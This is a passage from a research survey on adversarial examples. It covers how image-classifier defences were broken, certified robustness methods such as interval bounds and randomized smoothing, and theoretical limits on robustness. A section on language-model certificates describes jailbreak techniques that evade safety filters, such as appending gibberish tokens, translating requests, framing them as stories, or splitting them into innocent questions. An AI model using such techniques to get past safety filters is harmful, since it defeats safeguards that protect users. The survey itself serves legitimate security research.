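| Coarse coding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
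| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training in stages | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Of the other three, a defence that switched off units at random fell to 0% accuracy. A detector, which its designers had not meant as a defence, fell to 5%. The last, which rebuilt MNIST digits with an image generator, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version of it would have had 0% accuracy, and that flaws in the rebuilding step happened to disrupt their best attack.

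Some defences fell to attacks that their designers had considered and dismissed. The random resizing paper called an attack covering many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out. Other papers reported results that should have been a warning. In the coarse coding paper, images computed against a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defence left it at 80%. More knowledge cannot make a competent attacker weaker, so the full-knowledge attack must have been failing for some other reason. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as a single-step attack beating a many-step one, or random guessing finding errors that a gradient-based attack misses.

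### Why adversarial training survived

The two defences that kept their reported accuracy both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks worked normally on the PGD-trained network and fooled it about as often as its designers had reported. The designers had also checked for the usual signs of a hidden gradient before publishing.

Adversarial training also uses the gradient to generate its attacks, so if another component hides the gradient, the network learns to resist only weak attacks, as it does when trained on the single-step attack. This explains why coarse coding with adversarial training, in the second row of the table, kept only 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

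### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After these results, more designers ran adaptive tests, attacking their own defences with methods tailored to them. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The 2020 examination of thirteen defences by Tramèr and colleagues was therefore a fairer test. All thirteen still failed, and in most cases accuracy under attack dropped to that of an undefended network. Every design team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

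One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless to attackers, and reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% with adversarial training added. The loss varied erratically over small distances, but Tramèr and colleagues recovered its general slope by averaging over 20,000 random points around each image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it.

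Another defence failed for a different reason. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores shifted too much, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector relied on common attacks producing unusual images. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, while attacks that seek the smallest possible change leave the image abnormally close to the boundary between classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image to bring its scores close to those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their attacks. Hidden gradients are a frequent cause of failure, but defences also failed because designers assumed that every adversarial image would share the traits of those produced by existing attacks.

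These attacks required no new techniques. The group concluded that the tools to test the defences properly already existed, but that designers had not applied them thoroughly enough.

### An ensemble defence and its test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more recent defence that looked promising for its design as well as its score. The design drew on the way human eyes constantly move and see an object at many levels of detail. The network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts. It makes a separate prediction from each of many inner layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still predicting a dog. To combine the predictions, it adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. It then takes something like the third-highest score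 for each class, so an attacker who fools only one or two layers gains little.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, both above the leaderboard's records. Attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target class was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a network with this property will also be robust.

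In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the version whose code was public, which had no adversarial training. They first checked the original attack by altering the network to guarantee that every image had an adversarial version nearby. The attack found that version only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the reported figures.

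They strengthened the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% under the standard AutoAttack suite and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. It fell to 32.6% when they computed the changes to the images on a copy of the network that averaged its layers' predictions. This showed that the original network's more elaborate combining rule had been hiding the gradient. Averaging over the network's randomness reduced accuracy to 27.5%, and further tuning reduced it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, the full sequence reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

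An earlier version of the attackers' report put robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this attack had broken the 8/255 limit on changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. The attackers acknowledged the error in December 2024, and the figures above come from their corrected report.

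Fort argued that the defence still has real robustness. Under correctly limited attacks, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, which is not trivial but is well below the published 48%. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people picked the same wrong label as the network. This agrees with the finding that attacks on some CIFAR-10 images change what the images appear to show. But two images can't establish how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial changes were recognisable.

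The implied forecast failed for the public version, which lost roughly four-fifths of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and seven-tenths on CIFAR-100. The attackers used only 100 test images, but sampling error can't account for drops of that size. The forecast is undecided for the adversarially trained version because its designers had not released those networks or their training code. Hidden gradients had spoiled adversarial training in earlier cases, which is a reason to doubt the 78% claimed for this version.

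### How much the failures prove

The failures are strong evidence that designers overestimate how reliable their own tests are. The 2020 results are the strongest evidence, because by then designers knew about hidden gradients and had tried to attack their own defences. The same has since happened with language models, where attackers broke twelve defences in a 2025 study.

The chance that the next defence will fail is harder to estimate. Apart from the two forms of adversarial training, none of the 32 defences kept its reported protection. If these were independent draws from all such defences, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten hold up. But many reuse the same few ideas, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

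Attackers might also have picked easy targets, and an attacker who fails has less to publish, but this bias is smaller here than it might seem. Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference and reported the two they could not break. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately chose one defence for each idea, but did so before attacking and reported every result. Bias in which defences get published and read probably matters more. Journals, conferences and readers favour high reported accuracy, and a weak test is one of the easiest ways to get it, so published defences may be worse tested than defences in general.

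The failures also do not show that a good defence is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues said that some of the ideas they broke might improve robustness in another form. Not every defence has collapsed, since PGD adversarial training still gives partial protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice but hard to scale to large models. Rando and colleagues regard defending against even small pixel changes as a largely unsolved problem in 2026, and add that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

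## Certified robustness and the hope for mathematical guarantees

As attackers broke one image defence after another, some researchers stopped testing against known attacks and looked for proofs that no attack within stated limits could succeed. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) argued that attackers were already winning, because being fooled even once could do serious harm. They wanted classifiers "guaranteed to be robust to adversarial perturbations", even when the attacker knows everything about the network.

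Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang asked in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They ended with the hope of "finally closing the chapter on adversarial vulnerabilities in the visual domain", which they called optimistic and made conditional on better proof methods and stronger definitions of robustness. They also presented certified defences as one promising way of "ending the arms race" in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the field as an attempt to "escape this cat-and-mouse game" in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

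They also expected proofs to reach larger networks. Wong and Kolter gave their method "some chance of success even in large networks", and Cohen and colleagues thought size was already no obstacle for theirs. None of them gave a date or a target accuracy. The hope depended on the proofs holding, the methods working for useful networks and the guarantees covering attacks that matter. The record is different for each of these conditions.

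### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input alters the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe. Attacks such as PGD give an upper bound, and *LiST* (2026) points out that the true figure lies between the two. For Wong and Kolter's network on handwritten digits, PGD produced an error rate of 4.11% and the proof showed that the rate could not exceed 5.82%, which left an uncertainty of only 1.71 percentage points.

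For other networks, the gap can hide real failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still labelled correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

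Exhaustive methods can determine whether any allowed change to an image would make a network misclassify it, but they take too long. In 2018 they could take several hours for one image on a network of a few hundred units, according to Raghunathan and colleagues. Most certified defences therefore use conservative methods, which either prove that an image is safe from such changes or give no answer.

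### Carrying bounds through a network

The simplest conservative method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest values the attacker can give each pixel, then works out the lowest and highest possible output of every neuron, one layer at a time. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the image is certified.

A two-neuron example shows how the bound loosens. Suppose the attacker can move an input x anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Neuron a computes 2x, neuron b computes x + 0.3, and the classifier outputs "cat" when a − b is positive. The interval for a is 0.8 to 1.2, and the interval for b is 0.7 to 0.9. Subtracting the highest b from the lowest a gives −0.1, and subtracting the lowest b from the highest a gives 0.5. This range includes negative values, so the method cannot certify the "cat" output. But a − b always equals x − 0.3, which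 stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so no attack can succeed. The method gets −0.1 by combining the lowest a, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest b, which requires x = 0.6, because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

Wong and Kolter's bound does keep such linear relations, and on this example it gives the exact range. The bound becomes looser at the next step, where most networks apply a function called ReLU that replaces negative values with zero. For a neuron whose input can range from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU is a bent line, which makes the worst case hard to compute. Wong and Kolter replace the line with the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle. At an input of 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The calculation therefore includes outputs that no permitted image can produce, and the excess can grow from layer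 to layer.

Finding the worst case within these regions is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would be far too slow. Wong and Kolter used duality, a result from optimisation theory, to get a slightly weaker but still valid bound from roughly one backward pass through a modified network. The pass also requires limits on every neuron's input, which take a lot of computation to find. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics card and used between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

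All these groups trained their networks on the bound itself. Raghunathan and colleagues warned that adversarial training can lead to networks on which its attack works badly. Training on an upper bound avoids this, since a loose bound can only overstate the loss.

The strength of the resulting proofs depends heavily on how the network was trained. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks of identical design, one trained on their bound and one on Wong and Kolter's. Their bound limited the first network's error to 35%, while Wong and Kolter's limited it only to 99%. For the second network, their bound gave 93% and Wong and Kolter's gave 26%. A network can therefore resist attacks well and still have no useful certificate.

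Gowal and colleagues found that networks can adapt even to crude intervals. They raised the attacker's limit slowly from zero during training, and the intervals became nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone bounded the error at 68.44%, and a slow, more exact solver lowered the bound only to 67.96%. Training with intervals is also fast. One pass through MNIST with a small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

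A related approach limits how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and an input change of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most L, then no input change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. L is called a Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers bound it by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, and they usually design each layer to keep its limit at 1.

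### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided reasoning about the network's insides. They add random noise to every pixel value, ask an ordinary network to classify the noisy copy, and repeat this many times. The answer is the class with the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the top class would win a share p of all possible votes and the runner-up a share q, then no change of total size below

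R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the answer. Total size combines the changes to all the pixels, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because changing the image only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. The worst case is a network whose boundary between classes is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. With σ = 0.5, a change of size 1 moves the cloud's centre two standard deviations towards that boundary, from 2.326 away to 0.326. The top class's share of the votes falls from 99% to about 63%, so it still wins. At a size of 1.16, its share falls to half.

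The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. The network must classify noisy images well, though, which means training it on them. Counting every possible vote is impossible, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Without certification, the classifier can answer on ImageNet with only about 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, although it declined to answer 12% of the time with that few.

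### Smoothing on large images

A radius of 1.16 protects a large image much less than a small one if the attacker may change every pixel. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change of size 1.74. Doing the same to the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph produces one of size 12.2. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about four times the standard deviation of the noise, so reaching 12.2 would require a standard deviation of about 3, three times the range from black to white. With a standard deviation of 1, their classifier's accuracy on unattacked photographs had already fallen to 44%.

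Cohen and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the same vote shares could extend the guarantee beyond R, because for any larger change, some network would produce exactly those shares and still be fooled. They suspected that other kinds of noise might give guarantees against other kinds of change.

They did not expect high resolution to be a handicap, because larger images can tolerate more noise. If someone enlarges a picture from 56 to 224 pixels a side, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the noise level σ and the certified radius could both be four times as large. This argument holds if the limit on the attacker's total change stays fixed. But if the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, the total size of the change also grows fourfold, and the extra resolution brings no gain. Smoothing is much better suited to attackers who may make only a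 small total change.

### Do the proofs hold?

The theorems have held, and new attacks cannot overturn them as they did earlier defences, but their guarantees are narrower than they may sound. A certificate shows that the classifier gives the same answer for every image close to a given one, but that answer may be wrong. With smoothing, unlucky sampling can also produce a false certificate, with a probability of at most 0.1% per image at Cohen and colleagues' settings. An attacker can sometimes stay within the certified radius and split the vote so evenly that the classifier declines to answer, which is a failure for anyone who needs a decision.

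A guarantee that is sound on paper can also fail in software. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius in the theorem from the radius a program computes. For a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, the true radius is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Computers round the result of every arithmetic step, so the computed radius can be slightly too large, and an adversarial example can exist within it.

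One remedy is to verify the certifying program as well, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) did. It came within 0.3 percentage points of the best unverified result on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its network was about 30 points behind the most advanced ones. Proofs have held as expected, except for problems caused by rounding, which can be fixed.

### Certified accuracy since 2018

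The early results show how quickly certificates improved on easy tasks and how much ordinary accuracy they cost on harder ones.

| Source | Images | Limit on the attacker | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 95.8% | 65% |
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 98.94% | 97.77% |
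| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 1/255 per pixel | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | total size 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | total size 2.0 | 57% | 19% |

On MNIST, the accuracy that could be proven came close to the accuracy measured by testing networks with attacks. Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% accuracy at the larger limit of 0.3, above the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' uncertified network achieved under attack.

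CIFAR-10 was much harder. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced the computation needed for training so that it grew in proportion to the network's size instead of its square. They also trained networks in sequence, each one handling the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At 2/255 this gave 63.59% certified accuracy, up from a previous best of 20%. At 8/255 it gave 29.05%, but the classifier labeled only 29.23% of ordinary images correctly. The group acknowledged that, despite the paper's focus on scaling, their experiments had not gone beyond CIFAR-10.

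Gowal and colleagues raised the 8/255 figure to 32.04% later that year, about 12 points below the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network still has today. The uncertified record has since risen to 73.71%. Networks built around a Lipschitz limit now have the best certificates at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". A few months later, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reported the best results yet for networks that use ReLU, but at 8/255 these results still trailed those of SortNet, an earlier Lipschitz network.

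Certified accuracy is much higher when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. By 2025 the best result on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% for changes with a total size of up to 0.141, which allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one colour value or about two-thirds of a step in all of them. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reported 44.3% at a size of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 gives a total size below 2.0, so the 12.5% is also guaranteed at 8/255, but this is a much weaker guarantee than the one Gowal and colleagues obtained from intervals in 2018.

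On ImageNet, the same 2026 method certified 32.7% of images at a total size of 1.5, with clean accuracy of up to 72.3%. It beat every method it was compared with, though this does not establish a record. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that methods using diffusion models outperformed its own on ImageNet. These methods use image generators that work by removing noise to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) showed that the cleaning step estimates the noise incorrectly, which makes the classifier less accurate, and improved the results by training the classifier to handle these errors.

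Lipschitz networks have also improved on ImageNet, where poor results had been the main criticism of them. *LipNeXt* (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters and improved on earlier certificates of this type by 8% for perturbations of total size 1 and by 3% for those of size 36/255. Accuracy was still rising as the models grew.

Certified defenses still require a lot of computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses different noise levels for different images, and training the part that estimates them took 2.5 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 but about 500 for ImageNet. The 2026 alternative to diffusion models runs 9 to 12 times faster but loses some certified accuracy on ImageNet.

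The expectation about scale has partly come true. Raghunathan and colleagues began with networks of 500 hidden units, and eight years later researchers could certify networks with a billion parameters on full-size photographs. But the guarantees that scaled best cover small total changes to an image. At the field's standard limit on CIFAR-10, certified networks lost much of their ordinary accuracy, and the main gains in robustness have come from networks without proofs.

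### Attacks outside the certified set

Wong and Kolter warned from the start that small pixel changes are "by no means the only set of possible attacks". They mentioned specially made glasses that had fooled face-recognition software and simple rotations that had fooled image classifiers. Wong and colleagues thought describing the changes a network should withstand was perhaps even more important than designing better networks.

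Researchers can certify defenses against some of these attacks, such as stickers, which let an attacker change a small patch of an image in any way. According to *ScaleCert* (2021), three earlier methods did well on small images but certified between 19.0% and 33.9% of ImageNet images against patches. ScaleCert did better, but it guarantees only that the system will detect the attack, not that it will recover the right label. Each new kind of attack needs its own definition and proof, so attackers can still switch to one that no certificate covers.

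### Certificates for language models

Text has no brightness scale, so certificates for language models assume a limit on how much text an attacker may add or alter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposed a method called erase-and-check, which relies on a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The method creates shortened versions of the prompt by erasing some of its tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, and runs the filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

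Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request to confuse the filter. The system erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, so one of the shortened versions will be the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system must reject the attacked version too. The certificate covers only harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, with no more than a fixed number of tokens added in a permitted pattern. The method has versions for tokens added at the end, for blocks inserted anywhere and for tokens scattered through the prompt.

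The filter has to check more versions of a prompt when the attacker has more freedom over where to add tokens. Twenty tokens at the end require 21 checks. In a 100-token prompt, a single inserted block of up to 20 tokens requires about 1,800 checks, and three scattered tokens require about 167,000. Running time is the method's main limitation. Extra checks also produce more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter clears every version. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless versions, and these errors were independent, it would reject about 19% of harmless prompts over 21 checks.

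Defenders can also apply smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing characters or words in many copies of a prompt and taking a vote on whether it is harmful. The proof then covers prompts that differ from a recognised harmful prompt in a limited number of places. This method has the same gap as erase-and-check, because both guarantees cover only small changes to harmful prompts that the filter can already identify.

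Most jailbreaks differ by more than a few tokens from any prompt the filter can detect. An attacker can translate a request, turn it into a story or split it into innocent questions, so the prompt need not be the original wording with a few tokens added. Increasing the erase length would not help, because deleting tokens cannot turn a paraphrase back into the original sentence. A proof that covered every jailbreak would also need a formal definition of harm, which does not exist. Proposals for AI systems with formal safety guarantees face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

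As of late 2026, the hope that proofs would end the contest between attack and defence has failed, except for the sets of changes that researchers have managed to certify. Raghunathan and colleagues were only mildly wrong, because they had made their hope conditional on "strong enough specifications of robustness". Researchers could easily write a specification for pixel changes, where the difficulty was accuracy, but they still lack one for jailbreaks.

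## Arguments that adversarial vulnerability cannot be removed

Some researchers tried to prove that no classifier could be safe from adversarial attack. Most of their arguments about images date from 2018. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier: robust classifiers may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

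Pessimists supported every explanation except the last with theorems about simplified data. Such a theorem can be correct and still be a poor basis for a forecast, because it applies to real images only if they resemble the simplified data.

### The geometry of high dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Each point is a list of 500 numbers, much as an image is a list of pixel values.

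The group trained a network on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then used PGD to search along the surface of the inner sphere from random starting points, and found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from where they started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a region can be, explains this. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, if they form a single round cap. On an ordinary globe the cap would extend from the north pole to about 78°N, and the average distance to it from a random point would be 1.37 times the globe's radius. In n dimensions, the average distance is roughly

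Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the share of points classified correctly and Φ⁻¹ is the function from the randomized smoothing formula. For p = 0.99 and n = 500, this is 2.326/22.4 ≈ 0.10. The distance is so short because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles, so a cap with 1% of the area must reach nearly to the equator. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. With one error in a million the distance is about 0.21, so ten thousand times fewer errors only double it.

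Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related bound. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The share of that class's points that are either misclassified or within a distance ε of a wrong answer is at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

V is the class's highest density divided by the density it would have if spread evenly, so an evenly spread class has V = 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is then 62% in 100 dimensions and 95% in 500. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it covers all but about one point in 7 million.

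The argument depends on how widely the data are spread. If a class is packed into a ten-millionth of the sphere, V is at least 10 million and the last of these bounds gives no information. Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and most of the variation lies along a few directions. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors at the far end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set covered 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from them, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allowed much more robustness than the network had.

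Shafahi and colleagues found that the number of pixels does not explain adversarial vulnerability either. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged if the attacker may make proportionally larger changes. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attributed at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. They also extended their bound from data on a sphere to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but the extended bound is weak under the field's usual threat model, which limits how much an attacker may change each pixel. They concluded that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", was "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data and on what the attacker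 may do.

Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that even the two spheres can be classified robustly, simply by measuring a point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) described a general method that also works for them. The theorem about spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result "a warning about geometry, not a proof" that robustness on real images is impossible.

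Gilmer and colleagues wrote that a similar result for real images would mean only that robustness requires fewer ordinary errors. Even this has not held on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training greatly increased robustness while ordinary errors rose from about 5% to 13%. The theorems are still valid, but the geometric argument has little support as a forecast about photographs.

### The trade-off with accuracy

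*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) made a different argument, based on the rise in ordinary errors. It proposed that this loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, and illustrated the idea with a toy dataset. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly towards the class.

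Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each shifted by 0.03 toward the correct label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, but a classifier that relies on that feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

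Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. After the attack, an example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. These ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Because the attacked examples look the same, it can classify at most a fifth of those correctly, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. At 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

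The argument assumes that the features an attacker can't reverse are not enough to determine the class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this by measuring how close images of different classes come to each other. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. One of their datasets, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers.

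| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Moving a CIFAR-10 training image by 0.031 leaves it at least 0.18 from every training image of another class. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest image is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. They also cited estimates that the lowest error any classifier could achieve on standard datasets under the usual attacks is zero.

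Building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, but a training set contains only a few thousand. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. The theorem therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the datasets are representative, but it does not show how to train one.

### Human vision

Human vision is another reason to think that robust classifiers exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) treats it as proof, since people are usually accurate and small changes to a picture rarely mislead them. Bubeck and colleagues also counted it as evidence that a robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

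Human vision is good evidence that a visual system can be far more robust than ordinary networks are, but it doesn't prove that perfect robustness is possible. By the rough estimate given earlier, people classified only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, even though the attack targeted a network. People have never faced the kind of attack that researchers routinely use on networks, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system.

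The strong claim that no classifier can be both robust and accurate therefore rests mainly on an assumption that does not hold for the standard datasets. But Tsipras and colleagues also made a weaker claim that has held up better. They argued that even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, networks may depend on fragile features, and would then lose accuracy if training made those features unusable.

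Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 images contain faint features that an ordinary network can use to classify them. When they removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The 1,024 directions with the least variation contain 0.02% of the variance. Using only those, an ordinary network reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, although the signal was far too faint for robust classification.

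### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines why the resistance to attack that a network learns in adversarial training does not carry over to new images. The group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

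"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" models two classes as overlapping clouds of random points in d dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. Learning one that also withstands changes of up to ε in every coordinate takes a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, whatever the algorithm. A classifier learned from one example has that example's noise in its weights. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push every coordinate against its weight, so the noise adds to the effect of the attack. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise and therefore the attacker's advantage.

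Whether robustness requires more examples depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every feature is either +1 or −1, and found that rounding each attacked feature to the nearer value removed the need for more examples. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST.

The group suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small for training a robust network of the usual kind. Later results have borne this out. Every CIFAR-10 record since late 2019 has relied on additional images, and Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set reliably raised certified accuracy by about 5%. The forecast was one of the less pessimistic ones, since researchers could collect or generate more images.

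Prach and Lampert proved that the need for data can be much greater. In their construction for a training set of 50,000 examples, each example has 22 large on-off features and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the 4.2 million combinations of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the class. A classifier can be perfectly accurate by reading the tiny feature alone, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. Following the rule would give perfect robust accuracy, but the training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. A trained classifier can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

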